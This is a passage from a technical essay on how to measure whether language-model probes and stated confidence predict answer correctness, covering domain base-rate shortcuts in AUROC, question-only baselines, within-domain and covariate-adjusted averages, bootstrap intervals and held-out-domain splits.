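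Results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model are similar. On ParaRel, the baseline falls from 0.860 to 0.533 and the probe from 0.899 to 0.687, so the gap grows from 0.039 to 0.154. On Explain, the gap shrinks from 0.160 to 0.089.

Some of the printed numbers are wrong. For Mintaka, the preprint gives the 8-billion-parameter model's original gap as 0.085, but subtracting the preprint's AUROCs gives 0.104. The Mintaka gap barely changes under the controls. For HotpotQA, one table gives an original AQE of 0.701 and another gives 0.684. The second value and the accuracy printed with it are identical to those for HaluEval, so they look like a copying mistake. The preprint uses 0.684 to get its original HotpotQA gap of 0.122.

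The HotpotQA results have a more serious problem, because the reported figures are inconsistent. When the comparison questions are removed, the gap in accuracy almost disappears, with the baseline predicting 76.0% of the marks correctly and the probe 76.3%, although their AUROCs are far apart. Llama gets 70.9% of these questions wrong, so the baseline beats a rule that always predicts "wrong" by about five points. Unless the baseline ranks the remaining questions worse than chance, that requires an AUROC of at least 0.59, but the preprint reports 0.554. The accuracies by question type, 84.8% for comparison questions and 68.3% for the others, are also inconsistent with Llama's accuracy of 32.7% over the whole dataset. The HotpotQA rows are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

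### Does subtracting the baseline work?

Subtracting the baseline AUROC from the predictor's assumes that the effects of question-side and model-side information add up. Scores would have to be measured from 0.50, since otherwise two useless signals would add up to a perfect 1.00, but even then the effects don't add up. In the science and history example, raising the within-domain AUROC from 0.50 to 0.60 increased the pooled AUROC by only 0.032, from 0.80 to 0.832. If the two domains had equal base rates and the predictor ignored the domain, the same within-domain skill would give a pooled AUROC of 0.60, which is 0.10 above the baseline of 0.50.

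The growing gap on ParaRel may be partly an effect of this kind. A simple model shows how much the scale matters. Assume that question-side and model-side information each produce a normally distributed score, with the same spread for correct and wrong answers, that the two scores are independent once the mark is known, and that the probe combines them in the best possible way. Their AUROCs then satisfy

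$$\left[\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{probe}})\right]^2=\left[\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{question}})\right]^2+\left[\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{model}})\right]^2$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Putting in the ParaRel figures gives a model-side AUROC of 0.78 before regrouping and 0.69 after it, so the model-side signal gets weaker while the gap doubles. It also falls on the other three datasets, from 0.73 to 0.70 on Mintaka, from 0.75 to 0.73 on HotpotQA and from 0.81 to 0.65 on Explain. These numbers shouldn't replace the published ones, because domain information is not normally distributed and a probe may combine its inputs badly. But they do show that a wider gap is no proof that the probe uses more model-side information.

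Seo and colleagues present AQE as a case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With two contributors, each one's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. AQE uses only the order in which model-side information comes second, because nobody can isolate that information and test it alone. Anything that both kinds of information could predict therefore counts as question-side.

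How much they share depends partly on the encoder. AQE assumes that what sBERT knows is independent of what Llama knows. *Masked by Consensus*, a preprint by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to doubt this. It found that two language models of similar size are either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Probes on an 8-billion-parameter embedding model performed nearly as well as probes on the tested model's own hidden states for factual questions, and equally well in mathematics. sBERT is hundreds of times smaller, but its vectors may still reflect how often a name appears in text, and models tend to know more about famous people than obscure ones. AQE would then include some information about what Llama is likely to know, and the gap would understate the probe's use of model-side information.

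The encoder can also make the baseline too low, because a vector that summarises a sentence may lose exact numbers, dates or spellings that help to predict correctness. A probe on Llama's hidden states could still use these details, and subtracting the baseline would then wrongly count their contribution as self-awareness. Seo and colleagues note that the baselines stay above 0.50 even after their controls, so some cues remain unidentified.

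Regrouping also changes the test questions, and on ParaRel the share of correct answers rises from 54.3% to 60.5%. This rise affects accuracy but doesn't directly affect AUROC. After regrouping, the baseline's accuracy is only 55.1%, below the 60.5% it would get by always predicting "correct". Subtracting that baseline from the probe's 66.8% makes the probe look better than it is.

Some evidence suggests that the new ParaRel questions are also harder to rank. Seo and colleagues tested a token-probability score whose ranking depends on training only through the number of probabilities it averages, so poor transfer to new domains should barely affect it. Its AUROC still fell from 0.710 to 0.595. Some of the probe's drop may therefore come from the questions, perhaps because base rates differ less among the new domains. With an instruction to answer in one word, however, the AUROC of the same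 kind of score rose from 0.692 to 0.731 and overtook the probe's.

If Llama is generally more confident in the domains where it is more accurate, pooling domains will inflate the AUROC of these token-probability scores too. Seo and colleagues don't compute an AQE gap for them, on the grounds that a single number can hold little information about the question, but a domain-only predictor's score is also a single number.

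### Labels, words and question length

When a dataset has domain labels, the simplest baseline is a domain-only predictor, which scores each question by its domain's base rate in the training questions. It needs no encoder, but it can't detect cues that the labels don't capture. For example, it gives every history question the same score, whether the question is yes/no or open, and whether it is about a famous battle or an obscure one.

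Kazei's dataset labels each question as a well-known fact, an obscure fact or an event after the training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B got 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of these right, respectively. The counts in each group imply an AUROC of 0.68 for a predictor that uses only this label. Kazei compares each probe with the best of four baselines. One uses the words of the question, one uses numerical features such as its length, and the other two add the domain and then the three-way label. The hidden states improved the prediction of correctness over the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test folds.

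The result depends heavily on the model. On PopQA, a set of questions about both popular and obscure subjects, hidden states added 4.4 points of accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei warns that the design slightly favours the probe, because it takes the best of 29 layers but only the best of four baselines. The measured advantage would be a little above zero even if the hidden states added nothing, which matters when the margin is two points but hardly when it is 25.

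Lugoloobi and colleagues use two baselines that need no domain labels. The first is TF-IDF, which represents a question by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. A linear classifier learns which words go with correct answers. The second uses only the number of words in the question. The table shows some of their mathematics results, as AUROCs averaged over three datasets. "Majority" means that the most frequent of five sampled answers was correct.

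| Model and criterion | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, single answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, single answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, majority | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning, majority | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning, majority | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

For the first model, the probe leads by 0.20, so neither individual words nor length can account for its result. Averaging over datasets also removes any gain from recognising which dataset a question comes from. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with a single answer, though, counting words works better than the linear probe, whose 0.68 would have looked like a moderate success if compared only with chance. A small neural network on the same hidden states reaches 0.75, only slightly above the length baseline.

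The word baseline is much stronger on programming problems. Its AUROC reached 0.86 for one model, while the best probe in that experiment reached 0.91. Certain words may identify types of task that small models almost never solve, much as relation types do in ParaRel.

TF-IDF treats a question as a bag of words. It can learn that "triangle" goes with wrong answers, but not that a problem takes five steps to solve, and it learns nothing about words that never appear in training. A probe can therefore beat it by a wide margin and still rely on the question's topic or difficulty. In the same study, predictions of how hard mathematics problems are for people had a rank correlation with actual difficulty of 0.72 to 0.74 for TF-IDF and 0.83 to 0.87 for the probes. How hard a problem is for people doesn't depend on which model answers it, so the probes' lead in that test must come from representing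 the question better.

### When the shortcut is in the answer

A question-only baseline can completely miss a shortcut if the predictor being tested also sees an answer. Some benchmarks pair each question with one correct and one false answer and test whether a detector can tell them apart. Half the answers in every domain are then correct, and the baseline gives both answers to a question the same score. Its AUROC is therefore 0.50, no matter how strongly the wording of the answers reveals the label.

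In the preprint *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) checked for this problem while comparing 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which supply ready-made answers. Their text-embedding check, TXTEMB, applies TF-IDF to the answer texts and uses nothing from inside the language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. Their own probe, DRIFT, uses changes between a model's layers and scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the ready-made answers. Its AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

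The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is better evidence than the check itself, which the preprint doesn't define clearly. The check's formula measures the similarity between the false answer and the reference answer. This gives one value per pair, so both answers would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.50, which means the reported figures must come from some other calculation. The preprint also gives two values for the check on the dataset HaluBench, 0.77 and about 0.50, and two for DRIFT on MedHallu, 0.55 and 0.89.

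Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a method if its AUROC is less than 0.05 above that of the text check, and attribute the method's success to the wording of the answers. Similar AUROCs justify suspicion but don't establish that explanation, since two scores can have the same AUROC while ranking different pairs correctly. The check also provides little information about domains, and could give no cause for suspicion on a dataset where a model's accuracy in science and history differs by 60 points.

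### Adding hidden states to a baseline

Researchers can also train a baseline on everything except the hidden states, then add the hidden states and see whether the score improves, rather than subtract one predictor's score from another's. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a preprint on how shortcuts in physics questions affect language models, includes such a test. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. The probe on its own scored 0.11 higher than a TF-IDF baseline but only 0.033 higher than a measure of the model's uncertainty, and the interval for the smaller difference also included zero.

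This design no longer requires AUROCs to be additive, and it accounts for any overlap between the baseline and the hidden states. If the hidden states describe the topic more precisely than the baseline does, the resulting improvement can still look like self-knowledge. A real improvement within domains can also look small on pooled data.

A stronger baseline reduces the first risk. In the preprint *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe read hidden states early in an answer, before the model had stated its conclusion, and predicted whether the conclusion would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Across questions, however, the hidden states did not beat every text-only predictor, and a fine-tuned language model predicted better from the visible text than simpler text features did. But a language model large enough to predict that well from a question may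 also have learned the answer, or which facts other models tend to get wrong. If such a baseline matches a probe, the probe may be relying on the topic, or the baseline may have learned some of the same facts as the tested model.

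## Scoring within domains and combining the results

Scoring a predictor separately in each domain removes the need to subtract a baseline, because recognising the domain no longer raises the AUROC. The procedure has four steps.

1. Assign every question to a domain before looking at the marks.
2. Compute the AUROC in each domain.
3. Report every value with the number of correct and wrong answers behind it.
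4. Combine the values into an average, and say how much weight each domain gets.

Researchers should fix the domain labels before seeing the scores, because anyone who tries several groupings afterward can pick the one that makes the predictor look best. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, the study of stated confidence in 33 models, assigned 56 of the 57 MMLU subjects to six groups in advance. It left out college medicine, which could have gone under either natural science or applied knowledge.

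The counts matter because 250 questions may include 100 wrong answers or only seven. They should include only questions for which the model produced a score. In the first version of the 33-model study, the software inserted a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one in the model's reply. This happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers, and the model's pooled AUROC was 0.530. After the correction, it was 0.800 on the remaining 518 answers.

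Researchers can check their code with a domain-only predictor, which should have an AUROC of exactly 0.50 in every domain. It won't if they compute each question's base rate from the other questions in its domain, a common way to keep a question's own mark out of its score. In the science example, each question the model gets right then scores 799/999, and each one it gets wrong scores 800/999. Every wrong answer ranks above every correct one, so the within-domain AUROC is 0. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a preprint, describes the same effect for repeated attempts at one problem. In the science and history example, computing base rates this way also lowers the domain-only predictor's pooled AUROC from 0.80 to 0.64.

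### Domains with only one outcome

If a domain's answers are all right or all wrong, there are no pairs of a right and a wrong answer to compare, so its AUROC is undefined. Researchers should leave such domains out of the average and report how many domains and questions they dropped. Filling in 0.50 would imply that the model has no skill in those domains, when its skill there wasn't measured. If five domains scored 0.70 and five had no wrong answers, filling in 0.50 would lower the average from 0.70 to 0.60.

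Dropping domains can also make comparisons between models unfair. A strong model may have no wrong answers in the easy domains, so its average covers only the hard ones, while a weaker model's average covers all of them. Comparing the models only on domains where each has both correct and wrong answers avoids this. ParaRel has extreme base rates, so this restriction may exclude much of its data.

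### Three averages

Let *P<sub>g</sub>* and *N<sub>g</sub>* be the numbers of correct and wrong answers in domain *g*, let *A<sub>g</sub>* be the AUROC within it, and let *K* be the number of domains. The macro-average gives every domain the same weight:

$$\text{macro-average}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_g A_g$$

Weighting by pairs gives every pair of one correct and one wrong answer from the same domain the same weight. The result is *W*, the within-domain part of the pair decomposition:

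$$W=\frac{\sum_g P_gN_g\,A_g}{\sum_g P_gN_g}$$

The covariate-adjusted AUROC weights each domain by its share of the correct answers:

$$A_{\text{adj}}=\frac{\sum_g P_g\,A_g}{\sum_g P_g}$$

In the science and history example, suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.70 within science and 0.50 within history. The macro-average is 0.60. The pair-weighted average is also 0.60, because both domains have 160,000 pairs. The covariate-adjusted AUROC is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66, because science supplies 800 of the 1,000 correct answers.

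The macro-average is the easiest to interpret, and researchers used it before the recent concern about domain shortcuts. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether the probability that a chat model gives to its chosen answer predicts correctness. They computed an AUROC for each of five datasets and took unweighted averages, reasoning that a single AUROC over all the questions would undervalue the smaller datasets. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and their MMLU sample had 6,000, so at equal accuracy MMLU would have 54 times as many pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

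A single score would also have hidden the weaker result on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. Averaged over 14 models, the AUROC was only 0.58 on WinoGrande, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 on four other datasets. The models answered WinoGrande questions about as accurately as the others, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), a preprint, uses the macro-average to exclude comparisons between parts of a benchmark that differ in difficulty. It reports the pooled results only in an appendix, with a warning that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods.

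The macro-average's weakness is that it gives a domain with three wrong answers as much weight as one with 300. Pair weighting gives the domain with three little influence, but it heavily favours large domains, because doubling the number of questions quadruples the number of pairs. White and Rapsomaniki (2014), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, describe the same effect in medicine, where comparing only patients of the same age weights each age by the square of its share. They suggest weighting each age by its share of the patients instead.

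Their data, from 349,137 people in 82 studies of heart disease and stroke, also show the effect of comparing similar people. They measured discrimination with the C-index, which is related to AUROC and measures how often the person with the higher predicted risk falls ill first. Studies that had recruited a wider range of ages tended to have a higher C-index. After adjustment for age, the C-index was substantially lower and was not significantly associated with the range of ages. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard subjects resembles a study that recruited both 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds.

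*Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2009) proposed the covariate-adjusted ROC curve for medical tests. A covariate is any property that may affect the scores, such as a patient's age or the hospital that ran the test. *ROCnReg* (Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio, 2020) gives the general formula, which averages the ROC curves for the separate covariate values, weighting each curve by how common its value is among people with the disease. For language models, domains replace covariate values and correct answers replace people with the disease, so each domain's curve is weighted by its share of the correct answers.

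Which answers count as "cases" affects this average. Hallucination researchers often treat wrong answers as the cases and look for a score that is high for them. Swapping the two classes and reversing the scores leaves ordinary AUROC unchanged, but the covariate-adjusted AUROC then weights each domain by its share of the wrong answers. In the example, this gives 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54 instead of 0.66. A paper that uses this average has to state which class it treated as cases.

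### Standardising scores by domain

Some researchers may prefer to put the scores of all domains on a common scale and then compute a single AUROC. The obvious way is to replace each score with its percentile within its domain, so that the median history question and the median science question both get 50. A predictor then gains nothing by scoring every science question above every history question. Movahhedrad and colleagues align score distributions across groups for the related purpose of removing differences in scale when they compare predictors.

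But percentiles do not recover the within-domain AUROC. Suppose a predictor ranks every correct answer above every wrong one in both domains, with no ties within a domain. In science, where the model gets 80% right, the correct answers occupy percentiles 20 to 100. In history, where the model gets 20% right, they occupy only percentiles 80 to 100. The model therefore gets a science question at the 40th percentile right and a history question at the 60th wrong, even though the history question has the higher percentile.

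Of the million pairs in the example, all 320,000 within-domain pairs are in the right order, as are all 40,000 pairs with a correct history answer and a wrong science answer. Of the 640,000 pairs with a correct science answer and a wrong history answer, only 460,000 are in the right order. The AUROC is therefore 820,000 out of a million, or 0.82, although the predictor's AUROC is 1 in each domain. The conversion removed the difference in base rates from the scores, but the domains' base rates still differ.

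Comparing each correct answer only with the wrong answers in its own domain solves this. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes the calculation. Each correct answer is assigned the share of wrong answers in its domain that have a lower score, counting ties as half. The mean of these shares over all correct answers is the covariate-adjusted AUROC. For the perfect predictor, every share is 1, so the mean is 1. For the predictor with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.50, the shares average 0.70 over the 800 correct science answers and 0.50 over the 200 correct history answers, so the overall mean is again 0.66.

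The corresponding ROC curve describes a system with a separate threshold for each domain, chosen so that the system accepts the same share of wrong answers in every domain. If a developer wants to accept at most 10% of the wrong answers in each domain, the curve gives the share of correct answers the system would accept. The developer needs marked answers from each domain to set the thresholds, and a way to tell which domain each new question belongs to.

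Janes and colleagues consider this point on the curve more useful than the area under it, because clinicians don't have to decide which of two patients is sick. In their example, two hearing tests for newborns have areas of 0.629 and 0.601 after adjusting for age and sex. With thresholds that wrongly flag 20% of healthy ears, the tests detect 35% and 33% of impaired ones. For both measures, the interval for the difference between the tests includes zero.

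### Uncertainty in small domains

An AUROC computed in one domain is usually much less precise than a pooled one. For a useless predictor without tied scores, the variance of the measured AUROC in a domain with *P* correct and *N* wrong answers is

$$\frac{P+N+1}{12\,PN}$$

With 125 correct and 125 wrong answers, the 95% margin of error for AUROC is about 0.07 in each direction. With the same number of questions but 230 correct and 20 wrong answers, it is 0.13. Adding another 1,000 correct answers would reduce it only from 0.132 to 0.128. The rarer outcome limits precision, so as models improve, researchers need many more questions to collect enough wrong answers.

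Researchers can estimate these margins for any predictor with a bootstrap. From each domain, they draw as many questions as it contains, with replacement, then recompute the domain's AUROC and the average across domains. They repeat this a thousand times or more and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two predictors, they score both on the same draws and compute the difference. The interval applies to the domains in the benchmark and does not show how well the predictor would work in other domains.

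Answers to the same question are not independent, so if the data contain several answers per question, the bootstrap should resample whole questions. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a preprint, resamples whole programming problems 2,000 times and scores every method on the same problems in each draw. Janes and colleagues likewise keep each baby's measurements together in the hearing data.

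Very small domains can also produce draws with no wrong answers, which leave AUROC undefined. In the 33-model study, GLM-5 got only three of 102 formal reasoning questions wrong, so about one draw in twenty from these questions would have this problem. Researchers can prevent it by drawing correct and wrong answers separately, the default in the software by Janes and colleagues. The interval remains very wide, though; the study gives 0.388 to 1.000 for this domain.

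A bootstrap interval can also be far too narrow. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC of 0.485 in the natural sciences has a published interval of 0.469 to 0.497, but it rests on seven wrong answers. The model may have given its highest confidence to all seven and to 159 of the 164 correct answers, which would produce the published AUROC (half of 159/164, or 0.485). Every wrong answer in every bootstrap draw would then have the highest confidence, because the sample has no wrong answers with lower confidence.

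If the model had low confidence in a third of its wrong science answers, its true AUROC in science could be about 0.66, but a sample of seven wrong answers would still include no low-confidence ones about 6% of the time. Seven wrong answers are therefore too few to establish that the model's confidence is no better than chance in science, though it may well be less informative there than in the applied subjects, where its AUROC was 0.889 with an interval starting at 0.794.

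The same problem makes it risky to weight AUROCs by precision, a standard way to combine estimates. An interval this narrow would give the science result about 50 times the weight of a typical result. In the 33-model study, averaging over models with such weights, as a check on the main results, lowered the mean AUROC for natural science from 0.662 to 0.534.

### What 33 models show about per-domain scores

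The study drew 250 questions for each of its six groups: applied and professional knowledge, factual recall, formal reasoning, humanities, natural science, and social and moral questions. Each model gave its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Scoring each of the 33 models separately on each group gives 198 AUROCs.

Half of the 198 AUROC values come from sets with 20 or fewer wrong answers, and 28 come from sets with fewer than ten. The median width of the 95% intervals is 0.202, and 36% are wider than 0.25. (The first version of the study, *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs* (2026), reported a median of 0.199.) With a typical interval, a measured AUROC of 0.70 could mean a true value from about 0.60 to 0.80, which covers most of the range between a weak predictor and a good one.

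To test how reliable the values are, the study repeatedly split the questions into random halves and compared the results. The models' pooled AUROCs correlated strongly between halves (0.868), but the pattern of a single model's six AUROCs correlated only weakly (median 0.157). So someone choosing a model for legal or scientific work shouldn't rely on that model's row in the table.

Averages over all the models are more stable. Applied and professional knowledge had the highest mean AUROC, 0.750, and ranked first in all 500 bootstrap draws. Formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662) were lowest, and the other three groups were too close together to rank. The applied group also had the lowest mean accuracy of the six, so the order does not simply follow the models' accuracy.

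The study calls its grouping "pragmatic". If the groups reflected distinct abilities, a model whose confidence works well in one subject should also do well in others from the same group. The study found no sign of this, since the correlation between subjects across models averaged 0.173 both within and between groups. Another sensible grouping might therefore give a different order.

Smaller groups would contain too few wrong answers. GPT-5.4 made 157 mistakes in the whole test, an average of fewer than three per MMLU subject. Its AUROC in a single subject would mean almost nothing, and many subjects would have no wrong answers. An average over many subjects can still be fairly precise, because independent estimation errors partly cancel. An average over six groups with intervals of typical width would have an interval only about 0.08 wide.

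### Pooled and within-domain AUROC for the same predictor

The 33-model study reports pooled and per-group AUROCs for every model, along with the number of wrong answers in each group. This is enough to calculate all three averages. The table includes models with some of the largest differences in either direction, and one with almost no difference.

| Model | Pooled | Pair-weighted | Macro-average | Covariate-adjusted | Pooled minus pair-weighted |
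|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.734 | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.719 | +0.021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.795 | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.763 | +0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.712 | 0.700 | 0.657 | 0.651 | +0.012 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.626 | 0.639 | −0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.649 | 0.687 | 0.695 | 0.696 | −0.038 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's pooled AUROC is 0.055 higher than its macro-average, but only 0.012 of that gap comes from comparing answers across groups, where recognising the domain can inflate the score. The other 0.043 comes from the weights. The model made most of its mistakes in the applied group and the social and moral group, where its confidence is also most informative, and the pooled AUROC gives these groups more weight than the macro-average does. To measure the effect of cross-domain pairs, researchers should therefore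 subtract the pair-weighted average from the pooled AUROC, since both weight the within-domain pairs in the same way.

Across all 33 models, the mean pooled AUROC and the mean pair-weighted average are both 0.697. Pooling changed the AUROC of individual models by between −0.038 and +0.026. The largest increase was for GPT-oss-120B, which has only 518 usable answers.

On GPT-5.4's answers, a predictor that used only the group's base rate would have had an AUROC of 0.60, so recognising the group would have helped. The model's stated confidence evidently did not reflect these base rates, since its AUROC was about 0.64 on pairs from different groups and 0.69 on pairs from the same group. Nobody had trained these confidences on the marks, so the result doesn't carry over to probes, where Seo and colleagues' ParaRel results suggest that pooling can have a much larger effect.

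The six groups are also broad, with about nine subjects each. A correct answer about marketing and a wrong one about law can still form a pair within the same group, so both columns may include some gain from recognising the subject.

Other per-domain results have the same limitation. In the preprint *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) train a small add-on network that reads a model's hidden states and attention patterns. For one small Qwen3 model, they report AUROCs of 0.95 in mathematics, 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on academic questions. These separate scores are more informative than a single figure, but the mathematics set combines questions from AMC 12, AIME (two years) and HMMT, contests that differ considerably in difficulty. If the model solves most AMC problems and few from HMMT, the network can raise its mathematics AUROC by recognising the contest.

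## Testing on domains absent from training

Within-domain scoring removes the reward for recognising a domain, but it doesn't show how a predictor performs on subjects absent from its training questions. A developer who trained a predictor on science and history may want to use it when people ask about tax law. Researchers test this with a held-out-domain split, which keeps every domain in the test set out of training. In the leave-one-domain-out version, they train on all domains but one, test on that one, and repeat until each domain has been the test set. MMLU's 57 subjects would need 57 rounds of training. That takes little compute for a linear probe on stored hidden states but a lot for a trained head that adjusts the whole language model, so researchers may hold out several domains at a time.

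A random split, by contrast, lets a predictor learn each domain's base rate in training and reuse it in the test, and this takes few questions. If 80% of the science and history questions go into training, the predictor gets 800 marked science questions, enough to estimate the science base rate to within about three percentage points. Even 25 questions would be enough to estimate it to within about 16 points, a small error compared with the 60-point gap between science and history.

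### An example from cancer detection

Medical researchers face the same problem when their samples come from several hospitals. Wan, Weinberg and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA fragments in the blood of 546 patients with colorectal cancer and 271 people without it (*Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing*, 2019). The samples came from institutions and commercial biobanks in the United States, Germany and Scotland.

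Before testing the DNA, they tested a classifier whose only input was the institution that supplied the sample. It reached an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.87 under ordinary cross-validation, which divides the samples at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn. The laboratory's processing batch alone gave 0.72, the person's age 0.71 and the processing date 0.69.

Wan and colleagues then designed a separate split to remove each of these cues. For age, they tested on an age group that was absent from training, and the AUC of the age-only classifier was exactly 0.50, as it must be if everyone in the test group gets the same score. For institution, they split the samples by processing batch and discarded some to balance the institutions. The AUC of the institution-only classifier fell to 0.51, but its 95% interval, 0.28 to 0.74, is too wide to show that the cue was gone.

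Under the same split, the AUC of the full DNA classifier fell from 0.92 to 0.83. At a threshold that correctly clears 85% of healthy people, it detected 71% of cancers, down from 85%. Recognising the institution may explain some of this loss, but the balanced split also reduced the average number of training samples per round from 654 to 264. Wan and colleagues varied the amount of training data and concluded that the smaller training sets explained at least part of the drop.

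Their split for institutions balances a cue, whereas their split for age holds it out. Both methods work for language models. In the science and history example, a researcher could balance the data by keeping 200 correct and 200 wrong answers from each subject. Both base rates would then be 50%, and a domain-only predictor would have a pooled AUROC of 0.50, but 1,200 of the 2,000 questions would be discarded. Balancing prevents a predictor from raising its score by using base rates, but doesn't test it on a new subject. Holding a domain out does both, so a low score has more possible explanations.

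### Scoring each held-out domain separately

Leave-one-domain-out testing produces a different predictor in each round, and their scores may not be comparable. Suppose the predictor learns only the model's accuracy on the training questions, which is 20% for history and 80% for science. It then gives every science question 0.2 when trained on history, and every history question 0.8 when trained on science. Pooling the two rounds ranks every history question above every science question and gives an AUROC of 0.20, although a predictor without useful information should get 0.50.

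The error persists with many domains, because removing a high-accuracy subject lowers the average accuracy of the rest. With 57 subjects of equal size and accuracies evenly spaced from 30% to 90%, the same empty predictor would have a pooled AUROC of 0.29.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes this effect in cross-validation where each round tests a single case. The same effect arises when researchers compute a question's base rate from the other questions in its domain. It also appears when each round tests several cases, and it is worse when one class is rare. It could help or hurt a complicated predictor without anyone noticing.

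The remedy is to compare only scores from the same round. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that averaging the AUCs of separate rounds removes the downward bias of pooling, though the average varies more in small datasets. In a leave-one-domain-out test, this means computing an AUROC within each held-out domain, then taking one of the averages described in the previous section.

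AUROC can differ widely depending on which dataset is left out of training. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), a preprint on finding the step at which a model's reasoning goes wrong, left out one dataset at a time, and the AUROC of its main detector ranged from 0.592 to 0.913.

### What the split leaves open

Researchers who hold out several domains together often have scores from a single predictor, which they can pool without the error above. But pooling then lets the predictor raise its AUROC somewhat by recognising domains, since it may guess which test domains are easy even without training on marked questions from them.

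One basis for such a guess is the new domain's resemblance to a training domain. Suppose the model is strong in physics and weak in medieval history, and a probe trained on these two subjects is tested on chemistry and ancient history. The hidden states for chemistry questions probably look more like those for physics, so the probe may give them higher scores. If the model gets 75% of the chemistry questions and 30% of the ancient history questions right, scoring every chemistry question above every ancient history question gives a pooled AUROC of 0.73.

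Question format works the same way. A predictor that has learned to give yes/no questions higher scores will rank an unfamiliar domain full of yes/no questions above one full of open questions.

Near-duplicate domains leak base rates even more directly. MMLU lists college medicine and professional medicine as separate subjects, so training on one and testing on the other counts as a held-out-domain split. But the predictor can reuse the base rate it learned in training almost unchanged. The same happens with datasets that share material, such as Mintaka and Explain. Researchers can reduce the leak by grouping related domains and holding out the whole group.

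A question-only baseline, trained and tested on the same split, gives a rough idea of how much inflation remains when the test domains are absent from training. Seo and colleagues' baselines, for example, still had AUROCs above 0.50 on the regrouped ParaRel and Mintaka data.

### A two-by-two design

A held-out-domain split and within-domain scoring measure different things, and researchers can use both in one experiment. They train two predictors on the same number of questions, one with the test domains included in training and one without. They then test both predictors on the same questions and compute a pooled AUROC and a pair-weighted within-domain AUROC for each.

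The table shows invented results for two kinds of probe, A and B.

| | A, pooled | A, within-domain | B, pooled | B, within-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test domains present in training | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Test domains absent from training | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

In the top row, pooled AUROC is higher than within-domain AUROC by 0.28 for A and 0.10 for B. This difference measures how much of the pooled score comes from differences in base rates between domains. From the top row to the bottom, within-domain AUROC falls by 0.01 for A and 0.15 for B, which measures how much of the learned signal fails to transfer.

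Probe A barely separated known from unknown questions within any domain, so its within-domain performance could hardly fall on new ones. Probe B had a useful signal, but most of it worked only in the domains it was trained on. If a study reported only pooled AUROC, both probes would show the same fall from 0.80 to 0.60. Readers might conclude that both had relied on base rates, which would be largely wrong for B.

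The bottom row still has gaps of 0.09 and 0.05 between pooled and within-domain AUROC. The gaps come from cues such as format and resemblance, which let the probes rank unfamiliar domains. A third probe might score 0.70 within domains, whether or not those domains were in training. It would be the best of the three for new subjects, even if its pooled AUROC fell just as far.

### From trivia to arithmetic and code

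Published studies seldom report results for all four cells. For example, Seo and colleagues' regrouping of ParaRel and Mintaka compares the two pooled cells. The earliest large test of transfer, by Kadavath and colleagues, reports the two within-domain cells, if each task counts as a domain.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes two versions of a "probability that I know" head, both trained on a language model with 52 billion parameters. One version learned only from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The other also learned from arithmetic problems, requests to write Python functions, and LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A question counted as known if more than half of the model's 30 sampled answers were correct.

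| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA alone | AUROC, trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
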